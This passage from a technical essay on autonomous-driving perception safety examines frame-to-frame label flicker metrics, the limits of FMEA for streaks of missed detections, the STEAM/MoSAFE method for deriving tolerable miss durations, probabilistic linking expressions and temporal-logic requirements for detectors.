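| SegEarth-OV | 15.73% |
| SegFormer | 25.39% |
| SAM, with classes assigned by the size of each region | 29.47% |

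SAM outlines regions without naming them, so part of its flicker may come from the improvised rule for assigning classes.

Jamwal then used depth and camera position to correct for the drone's movement, which lowered SegEarth-OV's average flicker over five scenes from 30.25 to 26.24 percent. Camera movement therefore explained only about 13 percent of the label changes, although errors in the depth measurements could account for some of the rest. SegEarth-OV's uncorrected average was almost twice its result in the single scene, so the ranking of the three methods in that scene may not hold elsewhere.

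Comparing several frames at once is a stricter test than comparing two adjacent frames. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) describes video consistency, which is the share of pixels whose predicted label stays the same over a window of frames, counting only pixels whose true label also stays the same. If a pixel's predicted label is wrong independently in 5 percent of frames, it stays the same across two frames about 90 percent of the time, but across eight frames only about 66 percent of the time. Computing the score requires no warping, but it requires labels for every frame in the window.

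Jamwal's main method divides the scene into cubes 20 centimetres wide and collects the labels each cube receives from frames across the whole video. The agreement score is the share of these labels that match the cube's most common class. The score averaged 0.957 over five scenes, but this may overstate stability. In a related analysis with three classes, 57.9 percent of the cubes had been seen in only one frame and scored 1 automatically. Cubes seen more than once averaged about 0.87.

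The score can improve when the measurements get worse. When Jamwal added random errors of 0.3 percent to the depth measurements, average agreement rose from 0.957 to 0.978. The errors scattered repeated views of one place across different cubes, which left fewer chances for labels to disagree. A stability score of this kind needs to be reported with the number of observations it is based on.

### Local errors in whole-frame scores

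A pedestrian whose label flickers barely affects an average over the whole image. If she covers 40 by 100 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, she accounts for 0.2 percent of it. Even if her label changed in every frame, the share of changing pixels would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Slightly steadier labels for the sky could easily cancel this out.

*PROVE* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software that erases objects from videos and fills in the background. Two common scores compare successive whole frames, one by their pixels and the other by a numerical summary of their content. To test these scores, the researchers took good results and removed some frames or replaced them with frames from elsewhere in the video. As the number of damaged frames grew, the scores hardly changed and sometimes even improved.

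Li, You and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the erased region, since the unchanged background dominates both scores. Their test doesn't isolate that explanation, because they removed or replaced entire frames. A more direct test would damage only the erased region.

Their own score, based on the proposed explanation, crops two successive frames to the area around the erased object and compares only the part that the software filled in both times. For driving, the equivalent would be to calculate flicker separately for each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, and report the worst cases as well as the average.

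### Constant errors, empty outputs and delay

A detector that labels a pedestrian as a signpost in every frame is perfectly stable, as is segmentation software that always labels a pavement as road. Jamwal acknowledges that repeated wrong labels score well on stability, but could not check how often this happened because only one frame in each video had suitable labels for comparison.

A constant error can be easier to handle than a changing one. *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* (2026) compared two programs that estimate depth from camera images for a tracker that follows individual points. One had a steady bias, which the tracker could learn to correct. The other was more accurate at long distances, but its estimates flickered at short ones. The tracker scored 0.248 with the biased program and 0.224 with the flickering one, even after an extra step to reduce the flicker. This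 applies to measurement errors that a later program can correct, but a tracker cannot learn to correct for a pedestrian who is missing from every frame.

An empty output can score well even on a test of accuracy. Hong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3*, studied software that outlines a chosen object throughout a video. The usual score rates each frame separately and gives full marks for an empty output when the object is out of view. On average, the result is

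score = *v* × *d* × *q* + (1 − *v*) × *a*

where *v* is the share of frames in which the object is visible, *d* is the share of those in which the software finds it, *q* is the quality of the outline, and *a* is the share of the remaining frames that the software correctly leaves empty.

In videos where the object was visible about 20 percent of the time, a program that never outlined anything scored 80.0 out of 100, while SAM 3, a strong recent model, scored 78.7. Hong and colleagues then compared the outlines across the whole video at once, so that frames without the object did not add to the score by themselves. With this method, the program that outlined nothing scored 0 and SAM 3 scored 56.0.

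Smoothing creates a different problem because the delay it adds may not affect the score. In the earlier smoothing example, a pedestrian walking at a steady speed appeared 0.6 metres behind her true position. If she stays about the same size in the image, this offset is constant, so the centre-position error is zero.

Withholding new objects has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues suppress a detection until its track is more than ten frames long, which they acknowledge adds misses. At ten frames a second, this rule would hide a new pedestrian for at least a second. *WASABI* (2026) describes a milder rule for lane detection, which reports a new lane only after three consecutive matches. A standard accuracy score was 0.412 with this tracking step and 0.422 without it. The average drop is small, but it falls entirely on newly visible lanes. Measuring stability together with a streaming score,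 which compares each output with the current scene, would expose such delays.

### Danger and driving outcomes

Few of these scores account for which errors are dangerous. Zhang and Wang give every object's path the same weight, and Wang, Meng and colleagues take a plain average over all pairs of boxes.

Suppose a scene contains one pedestrian in the car's path and 49 parked cars. One detector flickers only on the pedestrian, with a fragment error of 0.44, so its average over all 50 objects is 0.009. A second is steady on the pedestrian but flickers equally badly on two distant parked cars, so its average is 0.018 and the first detector looks twice as good.

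Reporting results separately by distance, or for moving and static objects, helps a little. A driving team could also give more weight to objects that the car may reach within a few seconds. These weights must be calculated from the true positions and speeds, because a detector that gets a pedestrian's speed wrong might also give her the wrong weight.

None of these studies shows whether a better stability score leads to safer driving. Zhang and Wang tested their score only on recorded video, and Wang, Meng and colleagues did not connect their detectors to a planner. They give examples of how shaking boxes can produce a false speed or a false prediction that a parked vehicle is about to merge, but they do not measure how often this changes what a car does. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados call their tests proxies and say the results still need checking in navigation tasks. The earlier simulations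 with Apollo come closer because they varied the length of detection gaps and counted collisions, but they did not use a stability score.

An experiment could fill this gap by running several detectors with the same tracker and planner in a closed-loop simulator. It would record each detector's accuracy, stability and delay, and test whether stability helps predict collisions among detectors with similar accuracy and delay. The test would also need to be repeated with a different tracker, because a tracker that keeps predicting an object's position for a second without new detections may hide flicker that would make another tracker lose a pedestrian.

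## What one row per output leaves out

The sample row for the pedestrian detector gives the end effect of "pedestrian not detected" as the car not braking and possibly hitting someone. That describes a long streak of missed frames well but a single missed frame poorly. Nearly every entry in the row depends on which of the two the analyst has in mind, and the worksheet has no column for recording which it is.

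### The sample row, column by column

The effect of a missed frame depends on the frames before it. The tracker in the earlier examples confirms a track at the third hit in a row and deletes it at the fifth miss in a row. With that tracker, the same miss can have these effects:

| Before the missed frame | Effect of the miss |
|---|---|
| No track | The planner has to wait at least one more frame for the pedestrian |
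| Two hits in a row | The tracker drops the tentative track and needs three new hits |
| A confirmed track with no recent misses | None, because the tracker fills in a predicted position |
| A confirmed track and four misses in a row | The tracker deletes the track, and the planner treats the lane as free |

The effect of a failure also depends on what the car is doing. A car that is already braking for a red light may stop short of a pedestrian it never detected. In Molloy and McDermid's cruise control example, underestimating the relative speed of the vehicle ahead has a different effect when the car is pulling away from a standstill than when it is holding a set speed. They conclude that their tables need another column for operating modes.

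The severity of a streak of missed detections depends on its length. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The car has no track of her, can brake at up to 7.5 metres per second squared, and starts braking as soon as the detector finds her.

| Length of the miss streak | Distance left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 38.5 m | Stops by braking at 2.9 m/s² |
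| 0.5 s | 32.5 m | Stops by braking at 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m | Stops by braking at 6.4 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | Hits her at 31 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 m | Hits her at 49 km/h |

The timing of the streak matters as much as its length. If she steps out only 16 metres ahead, a half-second streak means the car hits her at 36 km/h, while a car that detected her at once would have just enough room to stop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that even a large lapse in braking may be harmless if the car can make up for it by braking harder afterwards.

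Analysts usually rate the worst case, so every row of the table would get a 10. This is cautious, but it gives a miss of a tenth of a second the same rating as one of two and a half seconds.

The occurrence rating in the sample row is based on 20,000 misses per million frames, or 2 percent. But the tracker's behaviour depends on how often five misses come in a row. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 15 seconds, or 150 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one such streak is about one in two million. If a miss follows a miss 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier Markov chain example, the chance is more than one in five. If occurrence were rated per million encounters, the detector with independent misses would get a 1 and the other would get a 10.

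A rate per frame can also make an ineffective remedy look good. Suppose the 20,000 missed frames consist of 15,000 isolated misses and 500 streaks of ten frames each. If retraining removes all the isolated misses and none of the streaks, 5,000 missed frames remain. The occurrence rating falls from 8 to 6 and the risk priority number from 320 to 240, as in the sample row, but the tracker still loses a pedestrian 500 times.

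The detection rating of 4 was based on a test on labelled images before release. If those images are separate pictures rather than consecutive frames, the test cannot reveal streaks, and the detection rating for streaks should be 10.

Detection during driving needs a time limit as well. In the example of the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the car must reach full braking within about 1.7 seconds. If the brakes take 0.15 seconds to build up pressure, a monitoring program has about 1.5 seconds to detect that the camera has missed the pedestrian. A program that takes two seconds to compare the camera's output with radar could detect every such miss, but too late to prevent any of the collisions.

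### Sequences of acceptable outputs

Some hazards have no row at all because no single output counts as a failure. Suppose the detector's specification allows position errors of up to 0.3 metres. A pedestrian walks away from the kerb at 1.5 metres per second, and the detector's error drifts from one end of the permitted range to the other:

| Frame | True distance from the kerb | Error | Reported distance |
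|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 m | +0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 2 | 0.15 m | +0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| 3 | 0.30 m | 0 | 0.30 m |
| 4 | 0.45 m | −0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| 5 | 0.60 m | −0.30 m | 0.30 m |

Every output meets the specification, yet together they show a moving pedestrian as standing still. The drift cannot continue without exceeding the limit, and a tracker that already had an estimate of her speed would partly discount it. A new track has no earlier estimate, so the planner may not predict that she will cross.

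Labels can cause the same problem. A detector could reasonably label a person pushing a bicycle as either a pedestrian or a cyclist. But if it alternated between the two, software following Uber's rule in Tempe would stop using the person's earlier positions at every change. A planner has the same problem if it keeps switching between passing a fallen branch on the left and on the right, although either plan would have worked on its own.

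An analyst might still find the drifting positions by starting from the tracker, with a row that reads "pedestrian's speed underestimated". But none of the failure modes listed for the detector would explain that row. Analysts may also give a component little attention because of its safety rating. ISO 26262 classes components outside its safety integrity levels as QM, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers can occur even when a component is rated QM.

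### The formal argument

The problem can be stated exactly. Let *s* be a sequence of outputs, and let *c* be the starting conditions, such as the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian and any existing track. Then

*h*(*s*, *c*) = 1 if the sequence leads to a hazard, and 0 if it does not

When applied to a recording, a table with one row per type of wrong output gives only a count of each failure mode, *T*(*s*), and an effect for each mode. The table can predict the hazard only if any two sequences with the same counts and starting conditions also have the same *h*.

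Two sequences of ten frames are enough to show that this fails. Both start with a confirmed track, and both contain five misses:

- H M H M H M H M H M
- H H H H H M M M M M

In the upper sequence, the tracker never has to bridge more than one missed frame at a time, but in the lower one it deletes the track at the tenth frame. Any rule based only on the counts must treat the two sequences alike, so it gets at least one wrong. An analyst who assumes the worst will overstate the danger of scattered misses.

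The drifting positions produce the opposite error, in which the table understates the danger. They contain no failures, so their failure counts are the same as a perfect detector's. Raising the severity ratings would not help, because the drift has no row in the table.

The argument rests on one premise, that each failure mode is a property of a single output. FMEA does not require this.

### Time in published tables

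In 2019 Rick Salay and colleagues adapted FMEA to classifiers, programs that assign each input to a class. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes their method, CFMEA, as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models, and does not mention duration or order. A classifier's natural failure modes are confusions, such as labelling a pedestrian as a signpost. A list of confusions does not distinguish a wrong label lasting one frame from one lasting two seconds unless the analyst adds the duration.

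Molloy and McDermid pay more attention to time. They start from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow in a plant. They adapt the words to perception:

- "Early" and "late" mean that the system identifies an object earlier or later than safe behaviour requires.
- "Intermittent" is their addition. It covers an object that appears in some images but not in others, and a classification that changes from image to image.
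- "Before" and "after", which concern order, they set aside for now. Their interest is in what the car's model of its surroundings contains, not in the order in which the software identified it.

They use Tempe as an example of both "late" and "intermittent". They write that the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, although the NTSB's record shows the label "bicycle" at that point. They also stress that an analyst can recognise the danger of "intermittent" labels only by knowing how the rest of the software reacts to them.

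Their worked tables cover 20 quantities in four functions: lane centring, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and collision warning. All 20 have a row for "intermittent". Only two, the braking command and the collision warning, have rows for "early" and "late". None of the rows gives a duration.

The effects of a failure are hard to determine without its duration. In the emergency braking tables, an intermittent reading of the relative speed leads to intermittent braking commands, with the consequence "May lead to driver frustration". A later row lists the same intermittent reading as a cause of the brakes not activating at all, which ends in a collision. Both rows can be right, since a gap of a tenth of a second might only annoy the driver and a gap of two seconds might be fatal.

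The tables also contradict each other about timing. One row lists early braking as the result of overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead. Another lists late braking, which is correct, because the car has less room than it estimated. A simple braking-distance calculation would have exposed the mistake.

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, instead analyses the process of developing a model. It divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and applies the type of FMEA that manufacturers use for production lines. Each failure mode, such as collecting too little data, belongs to a step and comes with a known remedy.

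Several failures in the data steps involve timing. If collection is slow, a model may learn from outdated recordings, for instance from the wrong season. Cameras, radar and lidar may be out of sync, and messages between them may get lost. For lost messages, Schmitt and colleagues recommend storing the data and sending it again. That works for a training archive, but in a moving car, a frame that arrives half a second late may no longer be useful.

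These are failures of development, so leaving out sequences of outputs on the road is not a defect in the method. A team could still add the failure mode "evaluation counts missed frames but not streaks" under "analyze model", one of the eleven steps in the process.

### Writing a duration into the row

A defender of FMEA can reply that the sample row was simply a bad row. Nothing prevents an analyst from defining a failure mode by its duration. With the same tracker at ten frames a second, better rows might look like this:

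| Failure mode | Effect | What the occurrence rating counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked pedestrian missed for up to four frames in a row | Usually none | Not needed |
| Tracked pedestrian missed for at least 0.5 seconds (five frames) | The planner loses her | Encounters with such a streak |
| Pedestrian first reported more than 1 second after she comes into view | The car brakes late | Encounters with such a delay |
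| Pedestrian's apparent speed wrong by more than 0.5 m/s for three frames | The planner predicts the wrong path | Encounters with such an error |

Much of the column-by-column criticism doesn't apply to these rows, because they separate harmless misses from dangerous ones and count encounters instead of frames. The last row also covers the drifting positions.

The vocabulary for such rows already appears in the US Department of Defense's checklist of 1980. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* cites a 1994 classification that separates intermittent failures from extended ones, and sudden failures from gradual ones. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International lists seven failure modes for driving functions, including "erratic/unstable", too late and too soon. Guidance in ISO 26262 also names faults in the messages between programs, such as delay, loss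 and wrong order. But those faults concern only delivery, so a stream of messages that arrive on time and in the right order would pass even if they all omitted the pedestrian.

The 2019 handbook's supplement for monitoring and system response, which SAE International's *J1739* (2021) has adopted, goes further. Analysts rate how often a fault occurs in customers' cars and how well the car can detect it and respond. The handbook ties the monitoring rating to the fault-handling time, which is the time the car has to detect the fault and react. This adds a time limit that the ordinary detection rating lacks. The supplement still requires a monitor that can recognise the fault, which is difficult when the software can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from an empty road.

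The Department of Defense's procedure also allows for failures that do not always cause harm. Its criticality number for a failure mode is

criticality = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*

where *λ* is the part's failure rate, *α* is the share of failures that take this form, *β* is the probability that the failure leads to the stated loss, and *t* is the operating time. An analyst could put everything about sequences into *β*. But *β* would not stay fixed when the detector changed. In the retraining example, if each streak of ten frames caused one loss, *β* would be 500 / 20,000 = 2.5 percent before retraining and 500 / 5,000 = 10 percent afterwards. An analyst who kept the old value would report a fourfold improvement where there was none.

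### Where the half second comes from

To write "0.5 seconds" in a row, someone has to work out that limit. The five-frame rule gives the moment when this tracker loses the pedestrian, but not the moment when the car can no longer stop. For a pedestrian in the lane whom the car is not yet tracking, the longest tolerable streak is

(distance − speed² / (2 × braking)) / speed − response time

With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the limit varies widely:

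| Speed | Distance | Braking | Longest tolerable streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 40 m | 7.5 m/s² | 3.0 s |
| 15 m/s | 40 m | 7.5 m/s² | 1.4 s |
| 15 m/s | 40 m | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 0.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.4 s |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.03 s |

Therefore, the half-second limit for one wet road is wrong for most other situations. The limit also changes if another team shortens the tracker's memory or fits slower brakes, even though the detector stays the same. *The missing link* is named after this gap between what the vehicle must avoid and what its perception must achieve.

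In 150 frames, a detector can produce 2^150 different sequences of hits and misses, or about 1.4 × 10^45. No worksheet could list them all, but it does not need to, because the example tracker is always in one of eight states: no track, a tentative track with one or two hits, or a confirmed track with zero to four recent misses. A program that follows these states can process any of the sequences one frame at a time.

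Adding the car's distance in steps of 1 metre up to 80, and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second up to 20, gives 8 × 80 × 20 = 12,800 combinations. That is too many for a team to list by hand in a meeting, but a computer can check them all in moments, so the large number of sequences doesn't rule out analysing them. However, the analysis requires a model of the tracker, planner and car, which an analyst cannot derive from the detector's failure modes.

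### Notation, method or common practice

Notation is the smallest problem. A worksheet cell can hold "missed for more than 0.5 seconds" as easily as "missed", and a team can add columns for the starting conditions and the time limit. A limit that changes continuously with speed and distance is harder to record in a worksheet. The analyst can either write down the strictest value or refer to a separate calculation.

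A more serious limit is that FMEA normally traces one failure at a time, and the analyst has to name it first. The second miss in a streak is, strictly speaking, another failure of the same component. Even the Department of Defense's exception for undetectable failures would only extend the analysis from one miss to two, so a tracker that survives four misses would pass this check.

VDA, the German car industry's association, acknowledges part of this in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025). It recommends FMEA for software, including for faulty transitions between states, but warns that FMEA covers only the systems and functions known at the time. VDA considers this limit especially significant for software because of "complex state transitions and emerging behaviors". It says the monitoring supplement has the same limit because it also relies on known and defined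 operating states.

VDA offers event tree analysis for following a chain of reactions. The analyst starts from one event and branches at each safeguard that may work or fail. The tree shows the order of events, but one that branches two ways at every frame has 32 paths after five frames. VDA also describes the method as limited to individual paths rather than comprehensive.

Analysts commonly do less than the method allows. They have had words for late and intermittent failures for decades, yet Molloy and McDermid's tables, which use those words, contain no durations. The field is also young. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write that nobody has yet systematically studied the hazards and risks that arise from the limitations of neural networks in automated driving. Their claim is a little harsh on earlier work, but the shortage of such studies helps explain why there are few good tables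 to copy. The method is also poorly applied outside machine learning. *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Perreault and Gallegos, 2026) addresses the problem in complex design generally.

A team can correct the practice within FMEA by counting encounters instead of frames, testing on consecutive frames, and stating a duration and a time limit in each row. But FMEA alone would not show which durations are dangerous or which sequences of acceptable outputs need a row. The team would still need a simulation or a model of the whole loop to find that out.

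## Describing failures as patterns of errors over time

To judge how dangerous a streak of missed detections is, an analyst needs to know how long it can last before the car can no longer avoid a collision. To calculate such limits, Czarnecki and Kuwajima developed STEAM, a vocabulary for errors over time, and MoSAFE, a procedure that works backwards from dangerous vehicle behaviour to the detector errors that could cause it. Other researchers have built such limits into safety arguments or written them as rules that a program can check.

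### Patterns of behaviour and patterns of error

STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) builds on the account in ISO 21448 of how a functional insufficiency leads to harm. It treats a component's errors as a sequence and adds two kinds of pattern:

- A hazardous behaviour pattern describes how far and for how long the vehicle departs from what it should do. An example is "no braking for a total of two seconds or more while approaching a stopped vehicle".
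- A hazardous error pattern describes the errors of one component that can cause such behaviour, such as "at least 20 missed frames during the approach".

Each pattern covers many sequences. The 20 missed frames might form one streak or several.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a driving situation by whether they affect the sensors and whether they affect the harm. For a car that relies on a camera, the result might look like this:

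| | Affects the harm | Does not affect the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the camera image | A vehicle stopped ahead | The colour of that vehicle |
| Does not affect the camera image | Road friction | Can be ignored |

From this, the analyst can work out what to include at each stage. Friction changes the stopping distance, so it belongs in the model of the car's motion. Colour matters only later, when the team tests how often the detector misses a vehicle.

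### How much braking a car can lose

MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) begins with a simple model of the car and the road, without any perception software. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's worked case, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it stops after 15 seconds, 5 metres short of the vehicle. Its planner keeps recalculating the braking it needs to stop at that point:

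required braking = speed² / (2 × (distance to the vehicle − 5))

The brakes can deliver up to 8 metres per second squared.

The analyst then removes the braking for chosen periods. During these periods, the car behaves as if the road were empty, so it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until it reaches 15 metres per second.

The effect depends heavily on timing. If the car does not brake for the first five seconds, it can still stop at the planned point by braking at 3 metres per second squared. Near the end of the approach, a much shorter interruption causes a collision. Suppose it begins when the car has slowed to *v* metres per second and lasts *t* seconds. The car is then *v*²/2 + 5 metres from the vehicle. It covers *vt* + *t*²/2 metres while accelerating, and needs another (*v* + *t*)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. It just touches the vehicle if

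*vt* + *t*²/2 + (*v* + *t*)²/16 = *v*²/2 + 5

The shortest interruption that satisfies this equation lasts 1.97 seconds and begins when the car is travelling at about 2.5 metres per second, 8.2 metres from the vehicle. At ten frames a second, that is 19 full frames, so fewer than 19 frames without braking, out of the 150 in the approach, cannot cause a collision in this model.

Several interruptions can do less damage than one. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, the car loses 1.9 seconds of braking early in the approach and then has to brake at 2 metres per second squared instead of 1. It later loses another 2.1 seconds, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and hits the vehicle at 6 metres per second. The two interruptions total 4 seconds, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds leads to the same impact speed if it begins when the car has slowed to about 3.6 metres per second and is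 11.5 metres from the vehicle.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima state as a theorem that one interruption can always replace several and cause a faster impact, but they omit the proof. The theorem lets them consider only the total braking time lost instead of every possible sequence of interruptions. They then assign each total the worst ISO 26262 severity class it could produce, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

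| Worst possible severity | Impact speed | Total braking time lost |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | None | Less than 1.97 s |
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

The last figure, 7.83 seconds, is the time the car takes to reach the vehicle if it never brakes.

The published limit of 3.57 seconds seems to be wrong. The same equations of motion reproduce all the other limits in the table, but they show that an interruption of 3.37 seconds beginning at 6.9 metres per second already leads to an impact at 10.3 metres per second. The difference is only two frames, but it is in the unsafe direction.

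The severity classes are conservative. They depend on how much a collision changes the car's speed, and the calculation assumes that this change equals the full impact speed. If the two vehicles weigh the same, the change is only about half that.

### Working backwards to the detector

The next stage adds a detector, a tracker and a planner to the model. MoSAFE then uses the weakest precondition from programming theory, which is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given result. Programmers normally use it to prove that a program does what it should, but MoSAFE uses it to describe all the inputs that lead to a dangerous result.

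The analyst takes one component at a time, starting from the vehicle's behaviour:

1. **Vehicle:** Braking is missing in at least 19 of 150 frames.
2. **Planner:** It fails to brake in exactly those frames in which the tracker reports no vehicle. The tracker's output must therefore lack the vehicle in at least 19 frames.
3. **Tracker:** In the model, coasting through short gaps can hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 19 frames.

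The planner's condition is exact, but an exact condition for the tracker would have to distinguish all the ways misses can combine into streaks. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead use a simpler condition that includes every dangerous sequence along with many harmless ones. For example, if a tracker is already following the vehicle and drops it at the ninth consecutive miss, a detector that repeatedly misses the vehicle eight times and then finds it once would miss it in 134 of 150 frames without interrupting the braking.

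The limit of 19 does not hold for every tracker because the tracker model leaves out confirmation rules. The tracker in the earlier examples deletes a track at the fifth consecutive miss and needs three hits in a row to confirm a new one. Suppose the detector misses the stopped vehicle five times, then repeats a pattern of two hits and one miss seven times. It has missed the vehicle in only 12 of 26 frames, but the planner has received no track of the vehicle for 22 frames in a row. This 2.2-second gap is enough for a collision if it comes at the wrong moment. An analyst would have to add the confirmation rule to the tracker model and derive a new limit.

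The backward analysis stops at the detector because nobody can derive a usable precondition for a neural network that takes in whole images. The team instead measures how often the detector produces the dangerous pattern, separately for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather.

Under ISO 21448, developers should also identify the triggering conditions behind errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this is often impractical and not strictly necessary, since a miss may depend on image noise or on a background that nobody can easily describe. They consider measured rates enough for a statistical safety argument. But the rates are enough only if the test data represent the conditions on the road. A condition that nobody thought of could be missing from both the list of categories and the recordings. Knowing why a detector fails may help a team find such gaps.

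### Delays, speed errors and a check in simulation

The worked case assumes perfect measurements of the distance and the vehicle's own speed, and no reaction delay. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe how to relax these assumptions. To include a reaction delay, the analyst starts the scenario earlier and lengthens each interruption by the delay.

A second kind of pattern describes speed errors, which make the car brake too weakly instead of not at all. Since required braking depends on the square of the speed, underestimating the speed by 7 percent makes the braking about 14 percent too weak. In the model, the car still stops less than 2.5 centimetres beyond the planned point, because the planner keeps recalculating and brakes harder later. Even if the speed is underestimated by 29 percent, so that the car brakes at half the required level throughout, it stops less than 2 metres past that point,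 within the 5-metre gap.

If both kinds of error can occur, MoSAFE combines them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Each cause in this tree is a pattern over time. The analyst recalculates the limit on missed frames for the largest speed error still considered normal, so that two moderate errors together do not escape the analysis. The probability of dangerous braking is then approximately

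P(too many missed frames) + P(speed error above the normal range)

Czarnecki and Kuwajima justify the sum by noting that the two errors are rare and independent in their system. The sum would be an upper limit even if the errors were not independent, because it counts cases with both errors twice.

They checked the missed-frame analysis in a detailed simulator with WISE-ADS, a complete set of driving software from the University of Waterloo. After they adjusted the model to this car's braking and reaction times, it predicted that the car could safely miss up to seven frames if the tracker was not yet following the stopped vehicle. If the tracker was already following it, the limit rose to 16, because the tracker could keep following it through nine more missed frames.

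The researchers then removed the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the worst moment according to the model. They tested each length 100 times. Collisions occurred in none of the runs with 23 missed frames, 17 percent of those with 24, and all of those with 27. The model's limit of 16 frames was lower mainly because it assumed full acceleration during the interruption, while the simulated car accelerated more gently.

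This supports the model as a cautious estimate for one car and one situation. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent. The simulations also covered only unbroken streaks of misses at a time chosen using the model, so they did not test whether scattered misses are always less dangerous or whether misses at another time would be more dangerous.

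Czarnecki and Kuwajima nevertheless propose using the simulated result as the safety limit, by restricting how often 24 or more misses occur within 56 frames. This gives up the model's margin. The limit also applies only if the tracker is already following the vehicle, and would be far too lenient for a vehicle that comes into view late.

### From single frames to a safety case

A limit such as "14 missed frames in one approach" is useful in a safety argument only if someone can show how rarely the detector exceeds it. *The missing link* does this with a "linking expression", a formula that converts the miss rate per frame into the probability of a dangerous pattern.

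Its case study is also about a stopped car. The automated car travels at up to 40 km/h and uses the lidar detector PointPillars. From a combination of calculation and simulation, the researchers concluded that a collision requires at least 14 missed frames, out of no more than 55 in the approach. If the detector misses the car with probability *p* in each frame, and the misses are independent, the linking expression is

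P(14 or more misses) ≤ sum over *k* from 14 to 55 of C(55, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *k*)

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55.

The value of *p* comes from tests on labelled KITTI frames that showed a car ahead. The researchers separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others. To allow for chance, they used the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval instead of the measured rate.

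| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit used for *p* | P(14 or more misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not crowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

When each type of scene is weighted by how common it is, the total probability of the pattern is about 0.0001, or one approach in 10,000. The researchers assume one approach every 500 metres and count every occurrence of the pattern as a crash, which works out to at most about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. This is a demonstration with an academic detector, and the researchers do not claim that the result is acceptable.

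Crowded scenes account for almost 90 percent of the calculated risk because the sample is small, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. The detector missed the car in about three of 67 crowded frames, so the confidence interval is wide, and the formula turns a moderate difference in *p* into a 180-fold difference. Testing on more frames of crowded scenes might therefore remove most of the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

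The independence assumption is a more serious weakness, which *The missing link* acknowledges in the case of unusual cars. If one car in 1,000 were invisible to the detector, the dangerous pattern would occur in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated total, although the miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars, but a team would first have to know which cars are unusual for the detector.

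### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Engineers can use it to state which sequences of outputs are acceptable, and a program can then check recordings for violations. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, introduced in 2018, let engineers write such statements about the objects in a video, including their labels, confidence scores and track numbers.

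*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which also covers positions and shapes. With STPL, an engineer can require that an object's boxes in consecutive frames overlap, or that every 3D box contains at least one lidar point.

One of their requirements, prompted by the Tempe crash, is that the detector must label a new object within one second and keep that label until the object disappears. They illustrate a violation with six consecutive KITTI frames. The detector labelled the same person as a cyclist in the first two and a pedestrian in the third. For a less reliable detector, they suggest a weaker requirement, such as a correct label in four out of five frames.

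Suppose an engineer wants every tracked pedestrian to keep her identity, label and history for at least a second. In words: "If the software reports a pedestrian, then in every frame of the following second it must report the same track number with the label 'pedestrian', and with no less history than before." An illustrative formula in the style of STPL is

□ ∀*a*@*x*. ( C(*a*) = pedestrian → □ ( τ − *x* ≤ 1 → ∃*b*. ( *b* = *a* ∧ C(*b*) = pedestrian ∧ H(*b*) ≥ H(*a*) ) ) )

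The symbols have these meanings:

- □ means "in this frame and every later one".
- ∀*a*@*x* means "for every object *a* in the current frame", and stores the time of that frame as *x*.
- τ − *x* is the time in seconds since then.
- ∃*b* means "there is an object *b* in the frame now being checked", and *b* = *a* means that it has the same track number.
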